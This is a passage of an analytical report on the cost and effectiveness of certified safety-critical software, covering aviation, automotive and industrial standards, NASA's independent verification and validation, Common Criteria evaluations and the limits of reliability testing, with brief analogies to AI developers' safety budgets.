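The two estimates probably differ mainly because they compare different things. Hilderman estimates how the cost of a given program changes with its level. The lines-per-day figures compare typical Level A programs with typical Level D ones, and Level A programs tend to be harder to write at any level of assurance. Flight control software has to respond within a fixed time on a computer with limited resources, while a Level D program may do little more than log data.

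In COCOMO II, a program with the highest ratings for reliability (1.26), documentation (1.23), complexity (1.74) and processor load (1.63) needs roughly 4.4 times the effort of a program of the same size with nominal ratings. Reliability and documentation account for a factor of only 1.55, close to Hilderman's estimate, and the rest comes from the difficulty of the program. So there could be a four- to sixfold gap between typical projects even if certification itself has a much smaller effect.

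It seems reasonable to estimate that the same program costs 1.5 to 3 times as much at Level A as at Level D. The low end is Hilderman's figure. The high end is based on the Rockwell Collins percentages, which reach a factor of 2.2 at Level B, and assumes that the increase from B to A is about as large as the increase from C to B.

#### Ordinary software is a moving baseline

Another problem with comparing the costs of certified and uncertified software is that "uncertified" can describe very different development practices. Hilderman's baseline is a company between levels 2 and 3 of CMMI, a five-level scale of how well a company organises its development. Such a company already writes down requirements, reviews its work and keeps track of versions. A company that does none of this would have to add much more to get its software certified.

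Solcept's own rule of thumb makes the baseline explicit.

| Kind of development | Examples | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal product development | CMMI level 1 or below | 1 |
| Structured development | Level E, CMMI level 3 | 3 |
| Critical | Levels D and C, SIL 1–2, ASIL A–B | 5 |
| Highly critical | Levels B and A, SIL 3–4, ASIL D and perhaps C | 7 |

The largest proportional increase comes before any safety requirement applies. Going from normal to structured development triples the effort, while going from critical to highly critical software (Level A) adds only 40%. A Level A project costs 7 times as much as a normal project, 2.3 times as much as a structured one and 1.4 times as much as a critical one.

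Hilderman's estimates also vary with the baseline. Solcept cites another article by Hilderman that starts from basic development. It adds 50%, 50% and 40% to reach safe but uncertified software, then 40% for Level D and 30% more for Level B. Multiplied together, these increases put Level B at 5.7 times the cost of basic development, while Hilderman's other figures give 1.7 for Level B.

Different baselines don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. Rockwell Collins also assumed a company at CMMI level 2 or 3, and knew of Hilderman's range of 25 to 40%, but considered it far too low. According to Solcept's reading of the report, Level D alone adds 100 to 190% to the cost of ordinary software, compared with Hilderman's 15%. This is a factual disagreement that can't be settled without project records.

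Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year* estimates that Level A code might take one person-year to write and 6 to 10 more to certify. This sounds more extreme than the other two estimates because it uses writing alone as the baseline, whereas ordinary projects also test their code. If testing and debugging take half to three-quarters of an ordinary budget, as Hailpern and Santhanam estimated, a project with one person-year of writing takes two to four person-years in total. The certified project takes 7 to 11 person-years, so it costs 1.8 to 5.5 times as much, which is within the range of the other estimates.

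#### Redundancy

A Level A system has to be 100 times as reliable as a Level B system. Hilderman says software costs rise only a little between the two levels because designers get most of the extra reliability from redundant hardware, such as a spare flight control computer that takes over when another breaks. Hilderman accepts that this hardware greatly increases the cost of the product but counts only the cost of the software.

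Duplicate computers protect against broken hardware but not against programming mistakes, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. A manufacturer can pay separate teams to write different programs for the same job, but that would roughly double the software bill. None of the estimates so far would include this increase, because the number of lines per day would stay the same.

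#### Experience, size and money

Teams new to DO-178C pay more. Hilderman concedes that it is "never cheap, certainly not on the first project". The estimate in Aviation Week ranges from 6 to 10 person-years, depending on how familiar the engineers are with the process.

Cost per line also depends on a program's size. Solcept warns that very small projects cost more than estimates based on its factors, because the paperwork is large compared with the program. Very large projects cost more per line too. With the exponent from the Brazilian project, doubling a program's size multiplies the effort by 2.16.

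Companies can limit the cost by keeping the critical part small. Solcept advises separating the safety functions from everything else, so that only they incur the higher cost. Suppose a fifth of a program needs Level A and the rest needs Level D. Even with the sixfold estimate, the whole program costs only about twice as much as it would at Level D. The saving depends on showing that a fault in the less critical part can't disturb the critical part.

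Everyone who publishes these figures has something to sell. Hilderman's firm offers training and advice on reducing certification costs, and would lose customers who thought certification was unaffordable. Rockwell Collins made aircraft radios and had no reason to give Eurocontrol a low estimate of what new ones would cost. Companies that sell tools or ready-certified components benefit when certification looks expensive. Solcept quotes an estimate of $25 to $100 per line from Coverity, which sold bug-finding software. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* cites Real-Time Innovations, which supplies certified communication software, for a figure of around $100 per line in some cases.

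Prices are another reason to be cautious about the lines-per-day figures. *Toyota's Expensive Software* puts typical commercial firmware, the software built into a device, at $20 to $40 per line from specification to shipping, and reports that most people in the business guess Level A costs about twice as much. At the $50 an hour that Solcept uses for its conversions, the lines-per-day range for Level D implies $6 to $16 per line, which would make Level D software cheaper than ordinary firmware. At $150 an hour, Level D would cost $19 to $48 per line, which would remove the contradiction, and Level A would cost $100 to $400. Unless the hourly cost is that high, the Level D figures are too optimistic or leave out part of the work.

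### Cars and industrial equipment

The evidence for other industries is thinner. For cars, Solcept quotes an article on the 2018 revision of ISO 26262 that suggests the following multipliers, compared with a system that merely functions.

| Automotive level | Suggested multiplier |
|---|---|
| ASIL A | 1.5–3 |
| ASIL B | 2–4 |
| ASIL C | 5–8 |
| ASIL D | 10 or more |

The article offers these only as values a planner "could" consider. They imply that ASIL D costs at least three to seven times as much as ASIL A, with the largest step between B and C. Solcept's factors imply that ASIL D costs only 1.4 times as much as ASIL A. The two sets of figures differ about as much as the aircraft estimates do, and less evidence supports them.

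For industrial equipment, IEC 61508 at least sets a target failure rate for each level. *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001) lists those rates and the practices that become "highly recommended" at each level. A developer who skips one of these practices must justify the decision to the assessor. The rates below are for equipment that runs continuously.

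| Level | Hours of operation per failure | Examples of newly recommended practices |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million | Coding standards, functional testing, design reviews |
| SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million | Certified compiler, tests at the limits of each input |
| SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million | Tests based on the structure of the code, fault tree analysis |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion | Mathematical specification and proof, statistical testing |

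The practices accumulate, so a SIL 4 project also does everything in the rows above. Proof is probably the most demanding addition, but none of these sources gives a separate cost figure for SIL 4.

*The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) reports that Benediktsson applied COCOMO to the practices in the standard and estimated that SIL 3 software takes about 1.7 times the effort of a nominal product. Benediktsson also found that a company with a very mature development process could build SIL 3 software for no more than a disorganised company spends on ordinary software, a result Ganssle calls stunning.

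This result is less stunning because a mature company would also save money on ordinary software, so SIL 3 would still cost it more. The saving may also be smaller than Ganssle's summary suggests. Benediktsson and colleagues calculate that a company climbing from the bottom of the maturity scale to level 4 out of 5 saves about 25% on a 100,000-line program, which would reduce a multiplier of 1.7 to about 1.3. The saving would cancel the extra cost only for a program of around 10 million lines.

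We also can't assume that companies writing critical software have mature processes. Benediktsson and colleagues used trial assessments of software companies to examine 31 engineering processes on projects where a failure could threaten lives. They suggested that such projects need at least level 3 on a similar maturity scale, but only 36% of the processes reached it. The sample is small and the companies volunteered, so the industry as a whole could have been better or worse.

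### What a lower failure rate costs

In all of the estimates, costs rise much more slowly than the tolerated failure rate falls. Solcept's cost factor rises from 5 for SIL 1 and 2 to 7 for SIL 3 and 4. Moving up two levels divides the tolerated failure rate by 100, so each tenfold reduction adds about 18% to the cost. Level A systems must also be 100 times as reliable as Level B systems. At the midpoints of the lines-per-day figures, Level A software costs 1.9 times as much, or about 37% more for each tenfold reduction. Hilderman's figures give a much smaller increase.

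| Change in level | Tolerated failure rate | Cost of software | Source of the cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1–2 to SIL 3–4 | Divided by 100 | 1.4 times | Solcept |
| Level B to Level A | Divided by 100 | 1.9 times | Rockwell Collins, lines per day |
| Level B to Level A | Divided by 100 | Slightly higher | Hilderman |

The failure rates are targets for a complete safety function, including its hardware and backups, while the cost figures cover only the software. The figures therefore don't show that spending 40% more on software makes it fail a hundredth as often. The strictest target in IEC 61508 is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. No developer can test a program for that long, so the extra money pays for a more demanding process that experts judge appropriate for the target.

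## How much goes to independent checkers, and what do they find?

Under DO-178C, the independent checker can be a colleague of the person who did the work. Some customers want more independence and pay for independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which an organisation separate from the developer checks the software. IV&V usually has its own contract, so its cost is easier to find than that of most assurance work.

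### The Space Shuttle dispute

In the early 1990s NASA was spending about $100 million a year on maintaining, upgrading and checking the Space Shuttle's flight software. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) accounted for $3.2 million of that. The office that ran the Shuttle programme planned to end IV&V by October 1992. NASA asked the National Research Council, which convenes expert committees to advise the US government, whether it should continue. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) gives the committee's full answer.

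IV&V was only four years old at the time. After the Challenger accident in 1986, an earlier committee found that IBM, which wrote the main flight software, was also doing the checking that was meant to be independent. In May 1988 NASA gave that job to another company, Intermetrics, which started with a team of 40. Cuts had since reduced the team to 24, and it had stopped covering nine of its original fifteen areas.

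The programme office accepted that the checkers had been effective, and said it would have kept them if its budget were unlimited. But it thought that the developers' own checking was now mature enough, and that the money might do more good elsewhere.

The committee concluded that the software process was inadequate without IV&V. Its best evidence was the 37 error reports that the checkers had written or prompted. Twelve described "Severity 1" errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Another three described errors that could be as serious, but only in situations that procedures or physical limits already ruled out.

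Four of the Severity 1 reports concerned how IBM's software interacted with the backup software, which Rockwell wrote. One of these errors could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have destroyed the orbiter if the crew had needed the backup while aborting a launch. The committee thought such errors were easy to miss because each company had a reason to look only at its own part.

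The committee compared the $3.2 million with the roughly $2 billion that NASA paid for a replacement orbiter. On those figures, IV&V pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of losing an orbiter by 1 in 625, even ignoring the lives of the crew. The committee didn't do this calculation, and said nobody could accurately assess the risk of a software accident.

The error reports also allow a rough estimate of the cost per Severity 1 error. Four years of IV&V probably cost between $13 million and $22 million, depending on how quickly the staff shrank, or $1 million to $2 million per error. That is a good price if each error had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying an orbiter. We don't know whether they did, because NASA's severity grades didn't account for how likely an error was to cause harm. Later tests might also have caught some of these errors without IV&V.

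IV&V didn't catch everything. In May 1992, on the orbiter Endeavour's first flight, a routine for calculating a rendezvous with a satellite failed because it compared high-precision numbers with low-precision limits. The crew nearly had to abandon the mission. The committee cited the incident as a reason to extend IV&V to some functions that NASA considered non-critical.

The committee's verdict deserves some caution. NASA had told the committee not to evaluate how well Intermetrics did the work, even though the case for IV&V rested partly on that company's skill. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the evidence didn't support that conclusion about their own parts of the process. The committee replied that it had meant the process as a whole. NASA decided to keep IV&V permanently.

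### Three kinds of independence

In its final report, the National Research Council committee judged the Shuttle's checkers by three tests.

| Kind of independence | What it requires | Shuttle checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers have their own tools and took no part in development | Good |
| Managerial | The checkers answer to neither the developer nor the programme, and choose what to examine, how and when | Little |
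| Financial | Someone outside the developer and the programme controls the checkers' budget | Little |

The checkers failed the second test because a Shuttle software board decided which functions they could investigate. They failed the third because all their money came from the programme office. If that office came under pressure to save money, it could propose abolishing the group that was finding problems in its software. The committee recommended giving responsibility for IV&V to organisations outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated its software.

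More distance between checkers and developers also has a drawback. The Shuttle checkers routinely talked to the developers and commented on proposed changes, and both sides agreed that this had prevented some errors. The committee described the arrangement as a compromise between independence and teamwork. An AI developer that hires outside evaluators has to make a similar choice about how closely to work with them.

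### NASA's IV&V budget

NASA later ran IV&V as an agency-wide programme under its safety office, which gave the checkers more managerial and financial independence. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) examined how the programme used its money.

| Fiscal year | Facilities and programme operations | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, actual | $13.7 million | $26.2 million | $39.9 million |
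| 2013, actual | $12.3 million | $25.2 million | $37.5 million |
| 2014, budget | $13.6 million | $25.5 million | $39.1 million |
| 2018, planned | $13.0 million | $18.0 million | $31.0 million |

For 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed IV&V and funded 13. The president's budget would have paid for only nine, but Congress added $7.8 million for four more, at about $2 million each. One of the 13, a planet-hunting telescope, received money only to work out how much checking it needed. The four unfunded projects, three Earth-observing missions and a communications satellite, had to accept the extra risk or find another way to reduce it.

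About a third of the budget went on facilities and programme operations. In the early 1990s Congress directed NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an independent verification and validation (IV&V) building. Under the grant, a university corporation would own the building and pay to run it. NASA agreed to pay the running costs anyway, which came to $82.8 million over 20 years, including $993,000 to replace the roof.

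The auditors estimated that moving out of the building could save up to $9.7 million over four years. That would pay for roughly one more project a year, so the building's cost explains only part of the shortage.

The auditors also described one project that went without IV&V, a relay satellite called TDRS-K. In 2009 NASA identified its software as a candidate for IV&V but had no money to check it. The project arranged extra checks of its own, which were technically independent but not managerially or financially so. In orbit, the software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's operation, and ground controllers had to send up a correction. The auditors said IV&V might not have found the fault, but they confirmed that the IV&V programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function for this satellite and could have checked the software that controlled the gyroscope.

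NASA expected to request $31 million a year from 2015 to 2018. If spending on checking fell to about $18 million and each project still cost $2 million, the checking money would cover only nine projects. These were plans, and Congress had already overruled a similar one for 2014.

### Projects with and without IV&V

Error counts don't show what would have happened without the checkers. We need to compare similar projects with and without IV&V to learn that, and the few comparisons available are small.

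| Study | With IV&V | Without IV&V | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Software Engineering Laboratory, around 1981 | 2 projects | 2 earlier projects | Higher cost, no better quality |
| Virginia Tech, 1998 | 1 group | 1 group | Earlier detection, faster repairs, more robust software |
| Shuttle launch-day software, 1997 | 1 project with 9 components | None | 695 errors found, mostly during coding |

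The most detailed study is Page's *Methodology Evaluation*, from the Software Engineering Laboratory, which describes four projects that produced ground software for satellites. Projects of this type averaged 57,000 lines of code and eight person-years of work. On two of the four, a separate team checked the requirements and design, ran its own system tests and reported what it found, but did not fix anything. The team averaged just over one full-time person and added 16 to 18% to the development effort.

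The checkers helped most with requirements. From the start of coding onward, the share of errors that were requirements errors was 84 to 90% lower than on the earlier projects. But the finished software was no better. Both projects with IV&V had more errors per line in operation than the average for this kind of software. Complex design errors made up at least as large a share of design errors as before, and late errors were just as expensive to correct.

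The two projects also cost about 85% more than the earlier pair, relative to their size. That figure overstates the effect because the earlier pair had been unusually cheap. The two projects cost about 50% more than the average for similar projects, including the checkers' own time. Page attributes part of the developers' lower productivity to dealing with the checkers and part to "some other problems".

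By the laboratory's own figures, IV&V is unlikely to have paid for itself on these projects. Advocates often argue that it does, because it catches errors early, when they are cheap to fix. Page estimated that moving error correction from the final tests into the coding phase would save about 7.5% of development cost, but the checkers cost more than twice that. To break even, they would also have had to eliminate more than half the maintenance bill, which was about 15% of development cost.

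*Methodology Evaluation* is still weak evidence against IV&V in general. It covers only four projects, and the two pairs ran at different times. The laboratory was trying IV&V for the first time, and Page admits many mistakes. The checkers worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in a different part of the company, so they were less independent than the National Research Council's tests require. Page expected IV&V to be cost-effective on ground projects of at least 10 to 12 person-years and flight projects of at least 5 to 6, but had not yet tested this. A published account of the study, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, likewise concludes that IV&V improved neither the process nor the product in these cases.

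The Virginia Tech experiment, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), had a better design in one respect, because both groups worked from the same requirements. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for it. The group with IV&V found errors earlier and took significantly less time on average to remove them, and its software did substantially better in a test of correct operation. But there was only one group on each side, so however many errors the researchers analysed, they couldn't rule out that the group with IV&V had better programmers.

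The third study has no comparison group. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) counted 695 errors that checkers had found in software for updating the Shuttle's flight data on launch day. On the five components with a full set of early documents, the checkers found 88% of their errors before coding began, compared with 25% on the other four. This is a good reason to write the documents early, but it is little evidence about the value of IV&V, because checkers can't find errors in documents that don't exist yet.

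Neal and colleagues concluded that IV&V had reduced the project's lifetime cost. But they had no cost data and took the savings figures from earlier studies. They also didn't know how serious the errors were. McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, the company that did the checking.

I read these results as inconclusive, not as evidence of no effect. Together with the Shuttle figures, they do give some idea of what independent checking costs.

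| Work | Cost of IV&V | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, 24 checkers | 3% | All flight software work, about $100 million a year |
| Shuttle, 24 checkers | 5% | Payments to the developers, about $60 million a year |
| Shuttle, 40 checkers (estimated from the cost of 24) | 9% | Payments to the developers |
| Earlier studies cited by Neal and colleagues | 10–15% | Development cost |
| Satellite ground software | 16–18% | Development effort |

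For a new project, 10 to 18% seems a more realistic allowance than the Shuttle's 3%. The Shuttle's checkers were reviewing changes to existing software, and by 1992 they covered only part of it.

### Laboratory evaluation under the Common Criteria

Computer security has a commercial market for outside checking. Under the Common Criteria, a company writes a "security target" that describes how its product protects information, and pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against it. In the United States, a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Since 2002, US policy has required evaluated products in systems that handle classified information, with some exceptions.

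An undated university lecture, Young, in *Common Criteria Evaluations*, gives typical prices and durations, which appear to date from the mid-2000s.

| Level | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000–$170,000 | 4–6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000–$750,000 | 1–2 years |

The top of the EAL4 range may be too high for laboratory fees alone. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected sample prices from laboratories for levels 2 to 4, and its chart goes up to only $350,000. These fees exclude much of the vendor's own work. Laboratory officials said vendors took about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start.

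Inflation alone would have raised the prices by roughly 60% since then, to about $160,000–$270,000 for EAL2 and $480,000–$1.2 million for EAL4. Actual prices may have risen less if laboratories have become faster. One laboratory, CCLab, advertises four-month evaluations in *Common Criteria EAL4+*. This is marketing, and laboratories usually count from when the vendor signs a contract, whereas vendors count from when they decide to seek a certificate.

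A certificate may also be less useful abroad than it was in the mid-2000s, when member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. According to Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, the worldwide agreement now covers certificates only up to EAL2.

#### What the evaluations found

GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reported that nobody had measured how effective the US programme was. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found and the resulting fixes, but officials hadn't collected them because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors. The report suggested publishing summary figures that would protect the vendors' secrets.

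The limited evidence came from interviews and a survey. Programme officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that average held at EAL2, each fix cost roughly $30,000 to $85,000 in laboratory fees. Some of the flaws may have been trivial. One laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Vendors could also avoid fixing a faulty feature by removing it from the evaluation.

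Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. Ten said the products on the approved list weren't the latest versions. This is a problem for security software because an old version may contain flaws the vendor has since fixed.

Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, was harsher. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), he said of the evaluations, "You are testing the paperwork." That goes too far, since laboratories did test products, but 181 of 186 certified products were at EAL4 or below, levels that put more weight on documents than on the code. Paller thought vendors would do better to spend the money improving their products.

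Smith, a researcher who had worked on evaluations at a security company, took a more favourable view. In *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007), Smith accepts that evaluation makes products more secure and says that vendors have to decide whether it is the best use of their money. The two views are compatible, because an evaluation could improve a product and still do less for it than the same money spent on another programmer.

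The laboratories also depended financially on the vendors, who chose and paid them. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that vendors were switching evaluators when the first wouldn't give them what they wanted. Customers had little chance of noticing, since the full evaluation reports were confidential. Shapiro wanted laboratories to publish all their evidence, including the source code, so that customers could check the result themselves.

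## Does the extra spending make software safer?

A certification budget is a useful benchmark only if the money buys safety. The trials of IV&V were too small to show whether independent checkers make software safer, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of the whole certification process. The nearest substitute is a survey of people who do certification work.

### The 1999 survey

In the late 1990s, aviation companies complained that software certification took too long, cost too much and included steps of little value. The FAA asked a team of outside experts from NASA, two universities and two consultancies to investigate. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. The team sent more than 200 questions to 416 people at over 70 American companies and got 292 usable responses. Most respondents worked for equipment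 suppliers, and about two-thirds had at least ten years' experience in aviation software.

About 60% of respondents had worked on Level A software, and only they answered the questions on MC/DC, the strictest coverage test. Of this group, 67.5% called its cost substantial and another 7% called it nearly prohibitive. Most said they rarely (59%) or never (12%) found errors with it, while 25% found them occasionally and 4% frequently.

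But of the 116 people who had found errors this way, 21 said some were safety-critical. Several may have been describing the same error, since colleagues on one project could all reply. Even so, their answers contradict a common belief in the industry at the time that MC/DC never finds errors that matter for safety. One respondent wrote that the errors were rare but the hardest to find.

Hayhurst and colleagues then asked what each respondent's company would do if DO-178B, the edition in force, did not require MC/DC. Sixty-one per cent said their company would spend substantially less, 10% said it would spend nothing, and only 24% expected it to spend the same or almost the same. But when asked the same question about independence, the rule that a second person must do certain checks, 58.5% expected the same or almost the same effort, 27% substantially less and 3% none.

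| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would spend the same or almost the same if free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 79% (for audits against plans and standards) | 73% |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Independence | 48% | 82% | 58.5% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | No figure | Under 37% |
| MC/DC | 74.5% | 47.5% | 24% |

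Cost alone doesn't explain the last column. More people called traceability expensive than called independence expensive, yet more would keep traceability. Most people with experience of tool qualification (showing that software tools such as test programs are trustworthy) called its cost small or negligible, and 57% had found an error in a verification tool while qualifying it. But 63% said their company would do substantially less of it or none.

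More likely, companies keep the work that helps them day to day. Traceability is useful whenever a requirement changes, and 91% used the links to decide which tests to repeat, while 81% used them to work out what a change would affect. MC/DC and tool qualification mainly guard against rare errors, and a given team may never encounter one that matters. A company that judged by its own experience would then conclude that this work was a waste of money, which might be true or might only reflect luck so far.

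If this explanation is correct, voluntary budgets will tend to be too small to guard against rare disasters, even at companies that take quality seriously. A Level A budget includes work that most of these companies would cut if they could, so it is a poor guide to what they would spend by choice. The same would apply to an AI developer that sets its own safety budget.

These were guesses about what a company would do, from people who may have had no say in its budget. The team also couldn't draw a random sample, because no list of aviation software staff existed. Counting the errors found may also undervalue MC/DC, because the count leaves out errors that programmers avoided. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that MC/DC also forces teams to write detailed requirements, since tests based on vague ones would leave branches of the code untested.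 One survey respondent said that knowing MC/DC was coming had improved the design.

Some of the compulsory spending does look wasteful, though. Fifty-five per cent of respondents had to update documents late in a project, even though the changes affected neither safety nor maintenance, and in most of these cases the updates delayed approval. Forty per cent said they produced at least some data only for certification. Of 52 people who dealt with more than one FAA office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, and 61 per cent of those said it caused major extra costs. Hayhurst and colleagues add that high costs can reduce safety by delaying equipment that would prevent accidents.

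### What is known about the standards themselves

Several US agencies, including the FAA and the National Security Agency, paid for a broader study because of doubts about the value and cost of certification, according to *Sufficient Evidence?*, Rushby's presentation of the results. That study, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails, which development methods work and what certification achieves. Existing certification schemes had a mixed record, and the council judged some largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

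Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, which draws on the same study, gives examples. In 2001 a radiation therapy machine in Panama gave patients fatal overdoses, which Jackson blames on poorly engineered software, although the US regulator had certified it. Jackson says that Microsoft spends a fortune on Common Criteria certificates for its operating systems, while its own security measures are cheaper and more effective. Jackson also calls MC/DC extremely costly and says that studies have yet to confirm its benefits.

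A certified machine that kills people is evidence that certification can fail, but not of how often it fails or whether uncertified machines are less safe. Researchers would need failure rates for both to find out, and software has nothing like the databases that American regulators keep on car crashes. The National Research Council says the lack of a coherent source of information about software failures is an obstacle to assessing the industry at all.

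Little had changed seven years later, when Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who later reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C, held a 2014 workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* describes reliance on an untested standard as an experiment in which developers build the software first and learn later whether it is safe. Graydon and Holloway found no agreement even on what it means for a standard to work. A standard might catch faults before release, teach good practice, keep incompetent companies out of the business, or give a regulator the power to insist on changes. A study that measured one of these effects could miss the others.

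One proposal at the workshop, directly relevant to the cost of Level A, was to find out whether standards work better at the higher levels. Researchers could compare the number of dangerous faults that turn up in service in software of each level. But the companies hold the records, and they worry that competitors or lawyers would use them.

### Aviation's safety record

The best argument for the standards is that airliners are very safe. When Rushby revised the 2011 paper in about 2012, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Terrain warning systems, which compare an aircraft's position with a map, had largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, previously the cause of half of all aviation deaths.

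Rushby thinks DO-178B deserves some of the credit, but lists other possible causes:

- Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later designs and rules.
- Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change slowly, so one standard suits them all.
- A small number of experienced companies write most of the software.
- Aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers.

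Any of these could keep aircraft safe even if half the objectives in DO-178B were useless. Graydon and Holloway make the same objection, and add that nobody has measured the correlation between following the standard and flying safely. Measuring it would be hard because accidents are rare and some assessors are reputedly more lenient than others. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building safe software if the standards disappeared.

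The 1999 respondents were not sure either. Among those who had never worked on a system with a serious software-related error in service, only 37% said DO-178B had made a major contribution to that success. The rest said it had made a minor contribution or none.

The standard may still restrain the worst teams even if the best don't need it, and a survey of established aviation companies would largely miss that effect. Rushby worried that companies were outsourcing more software work to suppliers without a tradition of safety and supervising them less closely. If aviation's good record depended on that tradition, the same spending on certification might improve safety less in a newer industry.

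### Correct software with the wrong requirement

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had a new software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

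The software met its requirements, so a more thorough check of the code against them would only have confirmed that it was correct. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds, and its engineers had therefore graded one in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". To fix the problem, Boeing changed the requirements so that the software compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

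The fault was therefore in the separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon stressed that DO-178C depends on this process, which most of the cost figures for certified software leave out.

A milder accident had shown the same weakness in 1993. In Jackson's simplified account, the designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to block it unless the wheels were turning. An A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain and slid on the water without its wheels turning. The software blocked reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Jackson thinks someone might have noticed the flaw if the requirement had said "on the ground" and left the engineers to argue about how to detect that.

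Mistakes in requirements are common. In the 1999 survey, 28% of respondents had worked on a system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an official order to fix the aircraft, even though the software complied with DO-178B. Together they named 146 causes.

| Source of the error | Causes named | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 69 | 47% |
| Coding | 35 | 24% |
| Design | 32 | 22% |
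| Other or unstated | 10 | 7% |

Rushby goes further and says that essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors, but a quarter of the causes in the survey were coding errors. Rushby relied on published incident reports and anecdotes, which cover fewer and generally more serious events, so both could be right about the events they cover.

During design, engineers often add behaviour that isn't specified in any higher-level requirement. Under DO-178B, these additions are "derived requirements", and the team must send them back for a safety assessment. Only 9% of survey respondents said they did exactly that. Yet 22.6% had seen a derived requirement lead to a safety-related change in the system, so the step is worth doing.

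These figures suggest that a company with extra money for safety should spend some of it on deciding what the software should do. Once tests cover the code well, more tests will mostly confirm that the software meets its existing requirements.

### A billion hours without a failure

The standards prescribe a process partly because nobody can measure the result. Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner to be so unlikely that it never happens in the life of an aircraft type. Rushby turns this requirement into a number using an example fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each of those failures must happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

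*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) worked out how long it would take to test for such a rate. Its target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. These are the average waits for the first failure if the system only just meets the target.

| Copies under test | One failure per billion hours | One failure per billion ten-hour flights |
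|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,000 years | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 11,400 years | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 1,140 years | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 114 years |

Even these times are too short to give much confidence. If a system fails at a constant rate *λ*, the chance that it survives *T* hours of testing is *e*^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, testers need to run the system for long enough that one with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of surviving. That takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for one copy.

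Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They started with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for *T* hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is then

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After seeing 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another 1,000 at 50%. The chance of completing the next ten-hour flight without a failure is 99%, and the chance of a billion more hours without one is about one in a million. The observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

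Finding and fixing faults improves software more slowly as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's records from the testing of a command and control system, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

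Proving a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as much testing. The extra spending on Level A is far too small to pay for that much testing.

#### Cheap computing and slow systems

Butler and Finelli show that testing time becomes manageable when a program rarely receives an input and testers can run each case quickly. At ten inputs a second, testing to the ten-hour target takes over a million years. At one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, it takes 1.3 years. They doubt that many real systems meet both conditions, because a program with fewer inputs usually takes longer to process each one. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all of them.

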